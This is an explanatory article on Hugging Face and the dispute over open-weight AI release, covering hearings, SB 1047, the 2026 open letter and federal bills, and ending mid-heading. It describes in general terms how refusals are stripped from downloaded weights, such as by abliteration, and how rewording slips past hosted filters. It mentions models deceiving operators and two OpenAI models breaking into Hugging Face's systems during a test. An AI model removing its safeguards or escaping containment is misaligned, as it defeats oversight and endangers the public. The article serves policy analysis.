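# Hugging Face and the dispute over the risks of open-weight AI models

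## Hugging Face, open weights and how the dispute began

Hugging Face is a company with staff in the United States and France that runs the main website for sharing AI models. Developers upload models there, and anyone can download most of them for free and run them on their own machines. The company also publicly advocates this kind of open release, arguing that it spreads the gains from the technology, lets outsiders check how models behave and keeps a few large firms from controlling them. Some safety researchers, AI companies and lawmakers want developers to test the most capable models before releasing them, or to withhold them altogether. They fear that such models could help people make biological weapons or attack computer networks, or could escape human control. The dispute took shape in 2023 and is mainly about whether developers should publish their models' weights.

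### What publishing the weights changes

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a short program that does arithmetic on them. The program turns a user's text into numbers, combines these with the weights in layer after layer, and produces a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them gradually until the predictions are good. The weights determine both what the model can do and what it has been trained to refuse. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights makes a file of about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

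A developer of a closed model keeps that file to itself and runs the model on its own servers. Users send requests over the internet. The developer can see and filter these requests, ban a user who seems to be planning harm, fix a fault quickly or switch the model off.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and most of those controls no longer apply once they do. The user needs no account, and the developer doesn't learn how the model is used. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency that studied open weights for the Biden administration, listed this privacy among the benefits, because people can use such models without passing their data to a third party. It also means that nobody at the developer will notice a user who is working on something dangerous.

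People who have a model's weights can do research that a closed service rarely permits. Researchers at the University of Maryland, for example, developed a way to watermark AI text by hiding a statistical pattern in it that software can later detect. They needed to control how a model picks its next word, so they used OPT, a language model that Meta had released. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data, at a small fraction of the original cost. A clinic can adapt a model to its own records, and someone else can use the same procedure to weaken the model's refusals. Those refusals are often the only safeguard in a downloaded model, because the developer's filters and monitoring run on its own servers.

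A developer cannot recall a model's weights once other people have downloaded them. Hugging Face can delete the model's page, but the downloaded copies remain.

Gating is a middle option between open and closed release. The developer requires users to identify themselves, accept terms or win approval before they can download the model. This gives the developer some control over who receives the first copies but very little over what happens next, since an approved user can pass the file on. Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week, in March 2023, the weights were circulating on a public file-sharing network.

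Hugging Face's *written evidence (LLM0019)*, sent to the UK Parliament in 2023, describes release as a range from fully closed to fully open, with tradeoffs at every point. It also notes that people disagree about what "open source" means for a model. Many people in this dispute use the term for any model with public weights, even if the training data and code are secret. In a submission to the NTIA, Hugging Face (2024) also distinguished access to a model's weights from wide availability of the model. A closed chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is widely available although no outsider holds its weights, while a research model shared by ten laboratories is not widely available even though all ten have the weights. This distinction helps the company's argument because open weights are not necessarily to blame for harms that come from mass use, such as a flood of fake text.

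### What Hugging Face does

Clément Delangue, the chief executive, founded Hugging Face about ten years ago with Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf. Its website hosts models, datasets and small applications that let visitors try a model in the browser. The company also offers courses and writes free software for running, testing and fine-tuning models. Its AutoTrain product lets people with no technical skill train and use a language model. Hugging Face has also helped build models. It took part in BigScience, the research collaboration behind the BLOOM language model, and led a project on code-writing models with the software firm ServiceNow.

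The number of models on Hugging Face grew about fifteenfold in a little over three years. In June 2023 Delangue counted more than 200,000 models, 50,000 datasets, 100,000 applications and 15,000 client organisations. By September 2026 the site had more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, with over 18 million users and 200,000 companies (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*).

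Delangue said in August 2026 that Chinese models had accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, the largest share of any country (Stan, 2026, *American models broke into Hugging Face*). A few weeks earlier, two OpenAI models had broken into the company's systems during a test. A US law that bound only American developers would not affect downloads of Chinese models.

The company has its own safeguards. It provides the gating tools, moderates content and encourages developers to attach a model card, a standard document on what a model is for, how its makers trained it and where it fails. Margaret Mitchell, the company's chief ethics scientist, pioneered the format. She is also one of the company's main voices on policy, along with Delangue, Irene Solaiman and Yacine Jernite. Solaiman gave evidence to the House of Lords in November 2023 as head of global policy, and Jernite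 is a researcher who has led the company's work on machine learning and society. Hugging Face's website lists about three dozen of its policy papers from June 2022 to March 2026, most of them for US bodies and the rest for European and British ones.

### The hearing of June 2023

On 22 June 2023, less than seven months after ChatGPT's release, the US House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology heard five witnesses on AI and the national interest. They included Delangue and Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. Matheny had earlier worked on technology and national security at the White House. The committee's official transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), contains no direct argument between the two men. They mostly answered different questions, but their answers to one question are hard to reconcile.

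Delangue's opening statement was mostly about innovation. He said that the research papers and free software behind modern AI had been open, and that openness would now let small companies build on them. On safety, he claimed that open models let universities, charities and policymakers check on large private companies. He cited the watermarking research and a Stanford study of how well developers met the draft EU AI Act, in which BigScience was the only developer to score above 75% and many scored below 25%. The study largely measured what developers disclosed, so it is weak evidence on whether a model could help with an attack.

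Delangue (2023) was more guarded in the written version, *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue*. Delangue granted that a fully open system "can attract malicious actors", but argued that a closed one can hide illegal or harmful data from auditors. The testimony proposed documentation, gating, moderation and more public money for measuring risks, but not a legal duty to test a model before release.

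Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, asked the government to ensure that developers assess risks before they train a model. Developers would also have to run safety evaluations and red-team tests, in which experts try to make the model misbehave, before they deploy it. Companies would have to report developing or distributing very large models, and Matheny suggested a threshold of more than 100 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Federal contracts would require AI developers to protect large models from theft.

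The written testimony does not mention open models, but its proposals would have affected them. Publishing a model's weights means distributing the model, and BLOOM, which Delangue had just cited as an example of safe openness, has 176 billion weights. It is also unclear what protecting weights from theft would mean when their owner gives them away.

Matheny spoke about open release only when Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, asked how to balance open research against national security. He replied that people were still learning how the largest models could help with cyber weapons, biological weapons and mass disinformation. He said the government should therefore require some red teaming "before publishing or open sourcing the largest models", since nobody could take them back afterwards. A few minutes later Delangue added that secrecy had slowed the United States more than it had slowed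 China. The two statements are compatible, because testing a model before release doesn't mean keeping it secret.

Delangue and Matheny had disagreed more fundamentally earlier, when the chairman, Frank Lucas, asked each of them about regulation. Delangue wanted rules for particular uses in particular sectors, as with software, and none for the technology in general. Matheny thought this would not work for the largest models, because regulators may not know the dangerous uses in advance, so the model itself has to be tested. A rule about releasing weights applies to models, so it fits Matheny's view of regulation, and someone who holds Delangue's view will resist it even before weighing the risk.

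Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who said he generally supported open source, asked Delangue how America could stay ahead if its competitors could copy everything. Delangue replied that America led because of open science, and that its lead was shrinking as the field became less open. His example was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. The paper is a better example of open research than of open weights, since a laboratory can publish a method and keep the trained model private. Lieu noticed this difference and said that open research was fine, but that he could not see how companies would make money if they made everything open source. He asked to hear more about that later and changed the subject.

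Rumman Chowdhury, an AI auditor then at Harvard, suggested a way to get some of the benefits of openness without publishing anything. Companies would open their models to independent researchers, and the law would protect those researchers from lawsuits. This would help with auditing but do nothing for the small firms Delangue had in mind, which want to own and adapt the model they depend on.

Biological weapons had come up only in passing at the hearing, but by November 2023 they were near the centre of the discussion. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* described growing worry among US officials and leading AI companies, and compared it with the 1990s fight over bomb-making instructions on the internet, which Senator Dianne Feinstein had tried to outlaw. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI in October, under which the NTIA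 later asked the public what the government should do about models with widely available weights. Hugging Face sent its answer in March 2024, and from then on the argument was about weights in particular.

### Who stands to gain

Both sides have money at stake. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge for access to closed models, and an open model that does the same job for only the cost of computing takes customers from them or forces them to lower their prices. Limits on release would protect them from some of that competition. In its study, the NTIA warned that private control of the most advanced models could entrench the largest firms, though it called the effect of open weights on this uncertain. Delangue went further in POLITICO Tech's *The Hugging Face case for open AI*, saying that open models are necessary to keep big technology companies from gaining more market power. Matheny of RAND,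 which sells no models, had told Congress that many AI firms were asking for oversight because it was good for business. He meant that safety standards win customers' trust, as they once did for aviation, but a small competitor could take the same statement as a warning.

Hugging Face needs a steady supply of open models because hosting them is its business. Stan called Delangue's praise of open development convenient for such a company. Shahin Farshchi, another member of the hearing's panel, was a partner at Lux Capital, which had led Hugging Face's most recent funding round. He warned the committee about the dominance of Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

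On 3 September 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. Stanciuc (2026) calculates in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* that this is about 86 times the company's yearly revenue of some $150 million. It is also nearly three times the company's 2023 valuation. Nvidia sells chips to the closed laboratories too, but open models give it customers beyond a handful of giant laboratories, because every company that runs an open model for itself has to buy or rent processors. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had recently co-written an open letter in favour of open weights. When he announced the purchase, he promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it.

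The sale has yet to close. It is expected to do so in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). In late October, the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report cited in Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026).

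## The case for limiting the release of weights

Some critics of open release sell closed models, but their argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards without the developer knowing, and nobody can recall the copies. A developer who underestimated the model's capabilities therefore cannot correct the mistake. Few people in the dispute contest this. The critics conclude that someone should test what a model can do before its weights are released, but they disagree about who should do the testing and what should happen if the results are bad.

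### Why a mistake would be permanent

A language model acquires most of its knowledge early in training, when it learns to predict huge amounts of text. Its developer later trains it to refuse dangerous requests, but this mostly changes how the model responds, not what it knows. Someone with the weights can undo this training by fine-tuning the model on examples of answering such requests. Another method, called abliteration, needs no retraining. The user runs harmful and harmless requests through the model, compares the numbers it computes internally, and finds the pattern that goes with refusing. The user then edits the weights so the model no longer produces that pattern.

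Hugging Face hosts thousands of models with their safeguards removed, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank. Hundreds of these derive from gpt-oss, which OpenAI released with open weights in 2025. The count shows that removing refusals is easy and popular, but not that anyone has done serious harm with the result, and a model without refusals can only help with tasks it was already capable of. CFG's longer report, *Beyond the binary*, adds that users can weaken safeguards by accident while fine-tuning a model for an innocent purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change.

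Testing a model before release makes harmful surprises less likely but cannot rule them out, because it shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do. Months later, users may get the same weights to do more with better prompts, further training, or software that lets the model search the web and run code. By then, a developer who has published the weights can do little more than warn people. Publication cannot be undone, but a developer who withholds the weights can still release them later.

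OpenAI tried to anticipate such surprises with gpt-oss. Its staff fine-tuned the model to carry out malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Özcan and colleagues grant that this may seem sensible, but object that OpenAI judged its own model under its own rules, and against a baseline of available danger that rises with each new release. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

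Those Chinese releases also weaken the case for waiting. If an equivalent model will be on Hugging Face next month, one developer's restraint delays access by only a month. The argument from permanence is stronger for a model clearly ahead of every open rival than for one that merely matches what people can already download.

### Biology and alignment faults

Permanence would matter less if defenders gained as much from an open model as attackers did. They might in software, because a company can search its own code for flaws with the same model that a hacker uses, and can often release a fix within days. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks biology could be different. In a post that Anthropic published in July 2026, he worried that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials. He wrote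 that defence would take years even in the best case, and pointed to Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines.

Part of the case for limiting release is that an outbreak can spread faster than people can make and distribute a vaccine. If cases double every week and nothing slows the spread, they grow about a thousandfold in ten weeks. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was a record, and manufacturers took much longer to supply the world. Even if a model designed a vaccine in an afternoon, trials, production and distribution would still take months.

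This argument assumes that attackers lack knowledge. If they have more trouble acquiring laboratory skills or obtaining the virus, a model's advice adds less and controls elsewhere can do more. Özcan and colleagues, for instance, want stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Amodei himself presents the imbalance as a concern that should be resolved by testing.

His post also mentions alignment problems, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers intended. These problems can cause harm even when no user is malicious. If an open model turned out to deceive the people running it, those who never heard about the problem would keep running their copies. Outside researchers might well find the fault sooner if they had the weights, and someone could publish a repaired version, but each user would have to choose to install it.

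### From compulsory tests to withholding

Amodei's proposal is the mildest of those that would bind developers. It would require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He wants the tests to establish whether open weights add risk and whether developers can reduce it, and he mentions research by AE Studio and Anthropic on modular training as one promising way to do so. He doesn't specify in his post what result should stop a release.

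CFG proposes a tiered scheme in which developers would have to provide credible evidence that they could manage a model's risks before releasing its weights, with stricter conditions for more capable models. A lack of evidence would therefore count against release. For the most sensitive models, Özcan and colleagues suggest, only verified users with approved purposes might get the weights. Such restricted access would depend on those users not sharing the weights, which is hard to count on after Meta's experience with LLaMA.

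CFG compares two models from 2025 to show the need for common standards. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks. CFG acknowledges that those benchmarks did not match the measures of risk that Anthropic used, which weakens the comparison.

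Legal duties go further because they make a developer responsible for what happens after release. California state senator Scott Wiener tried to introduce such duties in 2024.

The strictest proposal is to withhold the most capable models. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, argued in 2023 that the risks of open-sourcing some highly capable models might outweigh the benefits, and that in that case developers should not open-source them, at least at first. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, from December 2026, would let the government enforce such a judgement by requiring developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing them.

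### California's SB 1047

Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Probably no released model had yet met both conditions. Developers of covered models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, protect the weights from theft and test whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

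The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Taken literally, this requirement included copies on other people's computers, so no developer could have lawfully published the weights of a covered model. Wiener amended the requirement to apply only to copies under the developer's control. This removed the threat to open release, but the requirement then gave no protection against a dangerous model once its weights were public.

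Liability was harder to fix because the developer had to guard against critical harm from both the model and its "derivatives", including copies that other people had fine-tuned. A company that has published the weights cannot inspect those changes.

Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, objected to the bill in a letter to Wiener on 8 August 2024. In the letter, which Mozilla (2024) published, they supported the bill's goals and its plan for a public computing centre. They objected mainly to requiring developers to give "reasonable assurance" about outcomes that nobody could responsibly certify, especially for derivatives. The bill stated that this did not mean full certainty, and the signers asked what it did mean. They compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.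 They added that making developers control their users would damage users' privacy.

The comparison with a word processor is a good argument against a duty to prevent all misuse, but SB 1047 did not impose one. The bill was about models that could materially help someone cause a catastrophe, whereas a word processor adds almost nothing to a kidnapper's abilities. The complaint about derivatives is stronger, because no test before release can cover every change that a stranger might make afterwards.

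The three organisations also worried about a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, which from 2027 could decide which models the law covered. They expected startups and universities to reach the computing threshold soon. They thought the bill's definition of open source was too narrow, since many developers attach legal or technical limits to open models to discourage misuse.

Wiener had already told critics in an open letter that open source had driven innovation and security in software for decades. A week after the joint letter, he announced amendments that met several of the objections. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, and removed the Frontier Model Division. Developers who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning someone else's model would have no duties under the bill, and the attorney general could seek civil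 penalties only after actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic had asked for some of these changes too. The hardest question for open release remained, because the original developer still had to take reasonable care over cheap modifications by others.

Mozilla continued to oppose the bill after the legislature passed it on 29 August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, for reasons that had little to do with open weights. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, although small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people would use a model in a risky setting. His objection about settings resembles Delangue's preference for regulating uses, but his objection about small models could justify a broader law than Wiener's.

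In 2025, California passed SB 53, a narrower bill from Wiener. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to be able to shut down their models. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that the law's effects may reach well beyond California.

### The open letter of July 2026

The next big exchange began with competition from China. The Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. US officials alleged that Chinese laboratories had got this far partly by distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. The administration weighed action against open models, including sanctions on the laboratories it suspected. Treasury Secretary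 Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but American models had no detailed safety standards yet, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* pointed out.

Twenty-five organisations, including Hugging Face, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, urged Washington on 24 July not to restrict open weights. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which they signed, argues that open weights let startups and public institutions build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, keep the AI market competitive and free customers from dependence on one supplier.

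The signers also conceded the central premise of the case against them, writing that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". But they argued that prohibition was the wrong response. Attackers already use advanced AI, so they said defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. They also argued that outsiders may not notice when a closed model fails, and that relying on a few such models creates single points of failure.

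Google and OpenAI added their names over the following weekend. Anthropic did not, and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused it of using safety concerns to defend its business.

Amodei answered on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a "public good". He argued that forbidding American companies to use Chinese models would not stop terrorists or criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, and such a government might never publish it. He asked for mandatory testing, tighter controls on chip sales to China, and action against large-scale distillation.

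Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its points about access, competition and customer control. But he rejected two claims he found in it, that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. His reading overstates the letter a little. Its signers wrote that openness "may be" an important path to safety and that defenders need comparable models, but they didn't say defenders would gain more. Their examples of defence come from cybersecurity, and they never mention biology, where Amodei expects attackers to have the advantage.

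The clearer disagreement is about timing. The signers want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants evidence before release. If released weights can't be recalled, a developer can't withdraw a model whose harms appear only after release. The signers could reply that a test can also demonstrate a danger. They endorse rigorous evaluation and red teaming but don't propose making either compulsory.

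Amodei acknowledges that the testing he proposes would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks China may agree to this for biological weapons, because preventing them is in its interest too. Without such an agreement, an American testing law would not stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3's successor. Export controls are similarly limited. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can work only at certain chokepoints.

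Not all defenders of open models were reassured. Masnick (2026), who runs the technology site Techdirt, replied in a headline that Anthropic just wanted to ban everything that made such models good.

### The bills before Congress

Congress had begun work on compulsory assessments by then. On 23 July, the day before the open letter, the Republican representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed a bill with stricter requirements for larger developers, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in deployment that requires an assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that had offered a model only as a hosted service would therefore have to assess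 that risk before releasing the weights.

That text defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Information doesn't count towards the risk if the public can already get it in similar form from a source other than an AI model. Developers could therefore argue that information is already available in libraries or through search engines, but not that a rival's model already provides it. The text also weighs a model's expected benefits against its risks, so the benefits of openness would count in an open model's favour. Its main duties fall on developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years, which leaves out universities and most startups.

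The FRONTIER Act has changed since July. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for rules on containing models after the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, now leads a revised version of the bill, and by early December it had two stronger rivals, Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third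 parties.

These powers would work differently on open weights. Schiff's approval requirement would apply before release, when the government could still keep a model off the internet. The SAFE AI Act's emergency orders could halt a hosted service but not the copies people had already downloaded. Those orders would be available almost at once, while most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to start. The act's liability rule could also reopen the question, which SB 1047 never settled, of whether a developer should be liable for a model that someone else has retrained. An older proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, explicitly counts releasing an open-source system as deploying it.

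In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined more than a dozen organisations in asking the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent evaluations (ARI, 2026). In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. The bill would let the government block a model that posed a risk of catastrophe, using damage thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). But Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

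Some lawmakers support a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, Dille (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers in December to preserve access to these models because they lower costs across industries.

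The latest policy paper on Hugging Face's website dates from March 2026, before the FRONTIER Act and its two rivals appeared. The day after the FRONTIER Act was introduced, Hugging Face signed an open letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The letter does not mention the bill or specify whether a compulsory test would be such a restriction.

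## Hugging Face's argument from marginal risk

In its March 2024 response to the NTIA, Hugging Face explained when it considers open weights dangerous. It based the argument on marginal risk, the harm that releasing a model's weights adds beyond what people could already cause with closed models, search engines and other tools. Marginal risk is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability.

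Suppose fraudsters steal $100 million a year with existing tools and would steal $103 million if a new model's weights were public. Many fraudsters might switch to the new model, and police might trace $50 million of the thefts to it, but the marginal risk would be only $3 million a year. The marginal risk would be negative if the model helped banks stop more fraud than it helped criminals commit.

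The harm without the release is harder to estimate than the harm with it, because the estimate depends on what would have happened instead. The developer might have offered the model as a hosted service or shelved it, or a rival might have published a similar model a month later. The marginal risk of the same release can be large or close to zero, depending on which alternative it is compared with.

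### The six-step framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face was one of the 25 authors, who also came from Princeton, Stanford, Meta and EleutherAI and wrote in their own names rather than their employers'. Hugging Face cited the paper to the NTIA a month later. For each kind of misuse, an analyst should:

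1. identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources;
2. establish how much of this misuse would exist without open models;
3. describe the defences that would exist without open models, such as spam filters or criminal law;
4. give evidence of the harm that open models add;
5. judge how easily people could defend against that added harm, including with new defences;
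6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

The authors applied the steps to two cases. They judged the marginal risk low when models are used to find software flaws. Attackers and defenders had both automated that search long before language models, and the authors knew of no attacker who had succeeded in automating it with an open model. A closed model would not obviously have been safer, since its host can't easily tell a security engineer's request from an attacker's. The authors judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once someone shares the fine-tuned model, other people can use it with little skill.

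The low rating for software flaws dates from early 2024. It was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and that better models would not greatly change the balance between them. Anyone relying on the rating now would have to recheck both.

Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier analyses of misuse and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't by itself show that open models increase the risk. Governments cannot use the framework to decide what to do while the evidence is thin. The Centre for Future Generations would require developers to show that they can manage the risks before releasing weights, whereas Hugging Face wants to avoid restrictions that the evidence doesn't yet support.

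The paper acknowledges that its method doesn't weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. It also sets aside AI takeover scenarios as speculative, so a release could pass all six steps without anyone having examined loss of control.

### What Hugging Face told the NTIA

Hugging Face told the agency that most risks from open weights resemble those of other software and depend on how people use the models. It argued that hostile states do not need open models, because they would probably prefer to build their own. This argument is more convincing for China than for a poor state that has skilled hackers but cannot train an advanced model. Even a state that could build its own model might save years by starting from an open one.

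For individuals and smaller groups, the company accepted that open weights can be riskier than hosted access. It gave three further conditions for this:

- The misuse needs fine-tuning that the hosted service doesn't offer.
- Software can easily recognise the malicious content.
- The hosted model's safeguards resist basic evasion, such as a reworded request.

According to this argument, hosting a model protects people only if the host can stop misuse. If the host's filter cannot distinguish ransomware from legitimate encryption software, or criminals can get past it by rewording their requests slightly, they can use the closed model too, and the open one adds less risk.

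Hugging Face presented these as conditions that should all hold, which is too strict. A host can also see who sends requests and how often, so it may ban an account over a pattern of requests that each look innocent. If hosted safeguards work, an attacker gains from any open model whose safeguards are easier to weaken, even when the misuse itself needs no special training.

The company called non-consensual intimate imagery "the most serious and pressing risk factor" of new models because of its severity, its novelty and scale, and the difference openness makes. It was less sure that open weights made voice cloning worse, since hosted services can do equal harm. As an example, it cited a faked recording of President Biden that had led the voice company ElevenLabs to ban an account.

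The models that worried Hugging Face most were small image generators, which fell well below the proposed computing thresholds and which a group with moderate resources could train from scratch. Partly for this reason, the company opposed using training compute alone to decide which models are dangerous. Biden's executive order used compute this way, and SB 1047 later used the same threshold. Hugging Face also expected developers to adapt to any single measure. The example shows that a compute threshold misses some harmful models, but a law meant to prevent engineered pandemics doesn't have to cover image generators.

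Hugging Face preferred safety by design, which means choosing a model's data and purpose so that it is harder to misuse. The developers of StarCoder 2, a code-writing model, had removed known malware from its training data so that it would be harder to fine-tune the model to write malware. The company recommended that regulators start with voluntary reporting, in which developers would disclose which repeatable tests they had run across a range of risks, but it wanted firm transparency requirements for commercial products.

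A regulator could learn a lot about testing from voluntary reports, but mainly from developers who already test. Under such a scheme, DeepSeek and Alibaba could have kept publishing models without presenting tests like OpenAI's.

The NTIA reported on 30 July 2024 that there was too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence on the risks and be ready to act if they grew. Like Hugging Face, the agency judged open models by the risk they added, and its conclusion supported the company's position on the models of 2024.

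### Ten small additions

A test that compares a new model with what is already available becomes easier to pass with every release. The Centre for Future Generations made this objection to OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, and an example with invented numbers shows why it matters. Before any open release, the chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people is 0.1% a year, or 100 expected deaths a year. Ten developers then release models in turn, and each model adds 0.1 percentage points to that annual chance.

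| Open releases so far | Yearly chance of attack | Added by the latest release | Added by all releases | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | – | – | 100 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points | 200 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.1 points | 0.3 points | 400 |
| 10 | 1.1% | 0.1 points | 1.0 points | 1,100 |

A regulator who blocks only releases that add more than 0.2 points would approve all ten, and the chance of an attack would grow elevenfold. The later releases seem even less dangerous in percentage terms, because the first model doubles the chance of an attack and the last raises it by only 10%, although each adds the same 100 expected deaths a year.

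The best reply is that the tenth developer cannot undo the other nine releases. Withholding its model would only lower the chance from 1.1% to 1.0%, so the developer should weigh that 0.1 percentage point against the model's benefits. Defences may also improve in the meantime. If stricter screening of DNA orders halved the risk, the yearly chance after ten releases would be 0.55%, which is still more than five times the original chance.

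This reply is correct for one developer's decision, but a government makes rules for all ten. If each developer reasons that its own restraint would change little, all ten will publish. A regulator could prevent this by limiting the total risk added since a fixed date. In the example, a limit of 0.2 points would stop the third release.

Kapoor and colleagues leave room for such a rule. In their second and third steps, analysts assess the risk and the defences without open models, so earlier open releases don't count as part of the baseline. Their fourth step also allows other baselines. The July text of the FRONTIER Act partly fixes the baseline by ignoring what rival AI models already provide.

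A fixed baseline also has a drawback. The third developer would lose the right to publish largely because of what the first two had done, and holding back might achieve little if foreign developers ignored the limit. No baseline would make a single test permanently sufficient. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm may follow, since later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections. It recommends explicit triggers for evaluating the change in risk.

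### When closed models become safer

The marginal risk of an open model can also rise when closed models get better safeguards, even if the open model stays the same. In another example with invented numbers, 100 people want a model's help with a crime and have no other source of it. The only capable model is closed, and its weak safeguards stop 10 of them. An open model of equal ability would help all 100, so releasing it would add 10 people to the 90 who already get help. If the closed model's developer improved the safeguards to stop 95 people, releasing the same open model would add 95.

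Under Hugging Face's own conditions, open weights are riskier when the safeguards on hosted models are hard to evade, so its case in 2024 depended partly on those safeguards being poor. It had some evidence that they were, including research on prompts that defeated the safeguards of both open and closed models.

A more recent comparison involves intimate imagery. In 2026 the European nonprofit AI Forensics tested nine highly ranked image-editing tools on Hugging Face, and seven undressed a woman in a picture when given a plain request. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). Stan also mentions a known way around the rules of Grok, another closed model, so closed models do not all protect people equally well. But the open tools made such images easier to produce for someone who knows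 no workarounds.

The marginal-risk argument implies that a closed developer strengthens the case for restricting its open competitors whenever it improves its safeguards. Hugging Face could fairly object to a rival setting the standard in this way, but the added risk would still be real, because the open model would offer criminals help they could no longer get elsewhere.

### Rules, gating and removal

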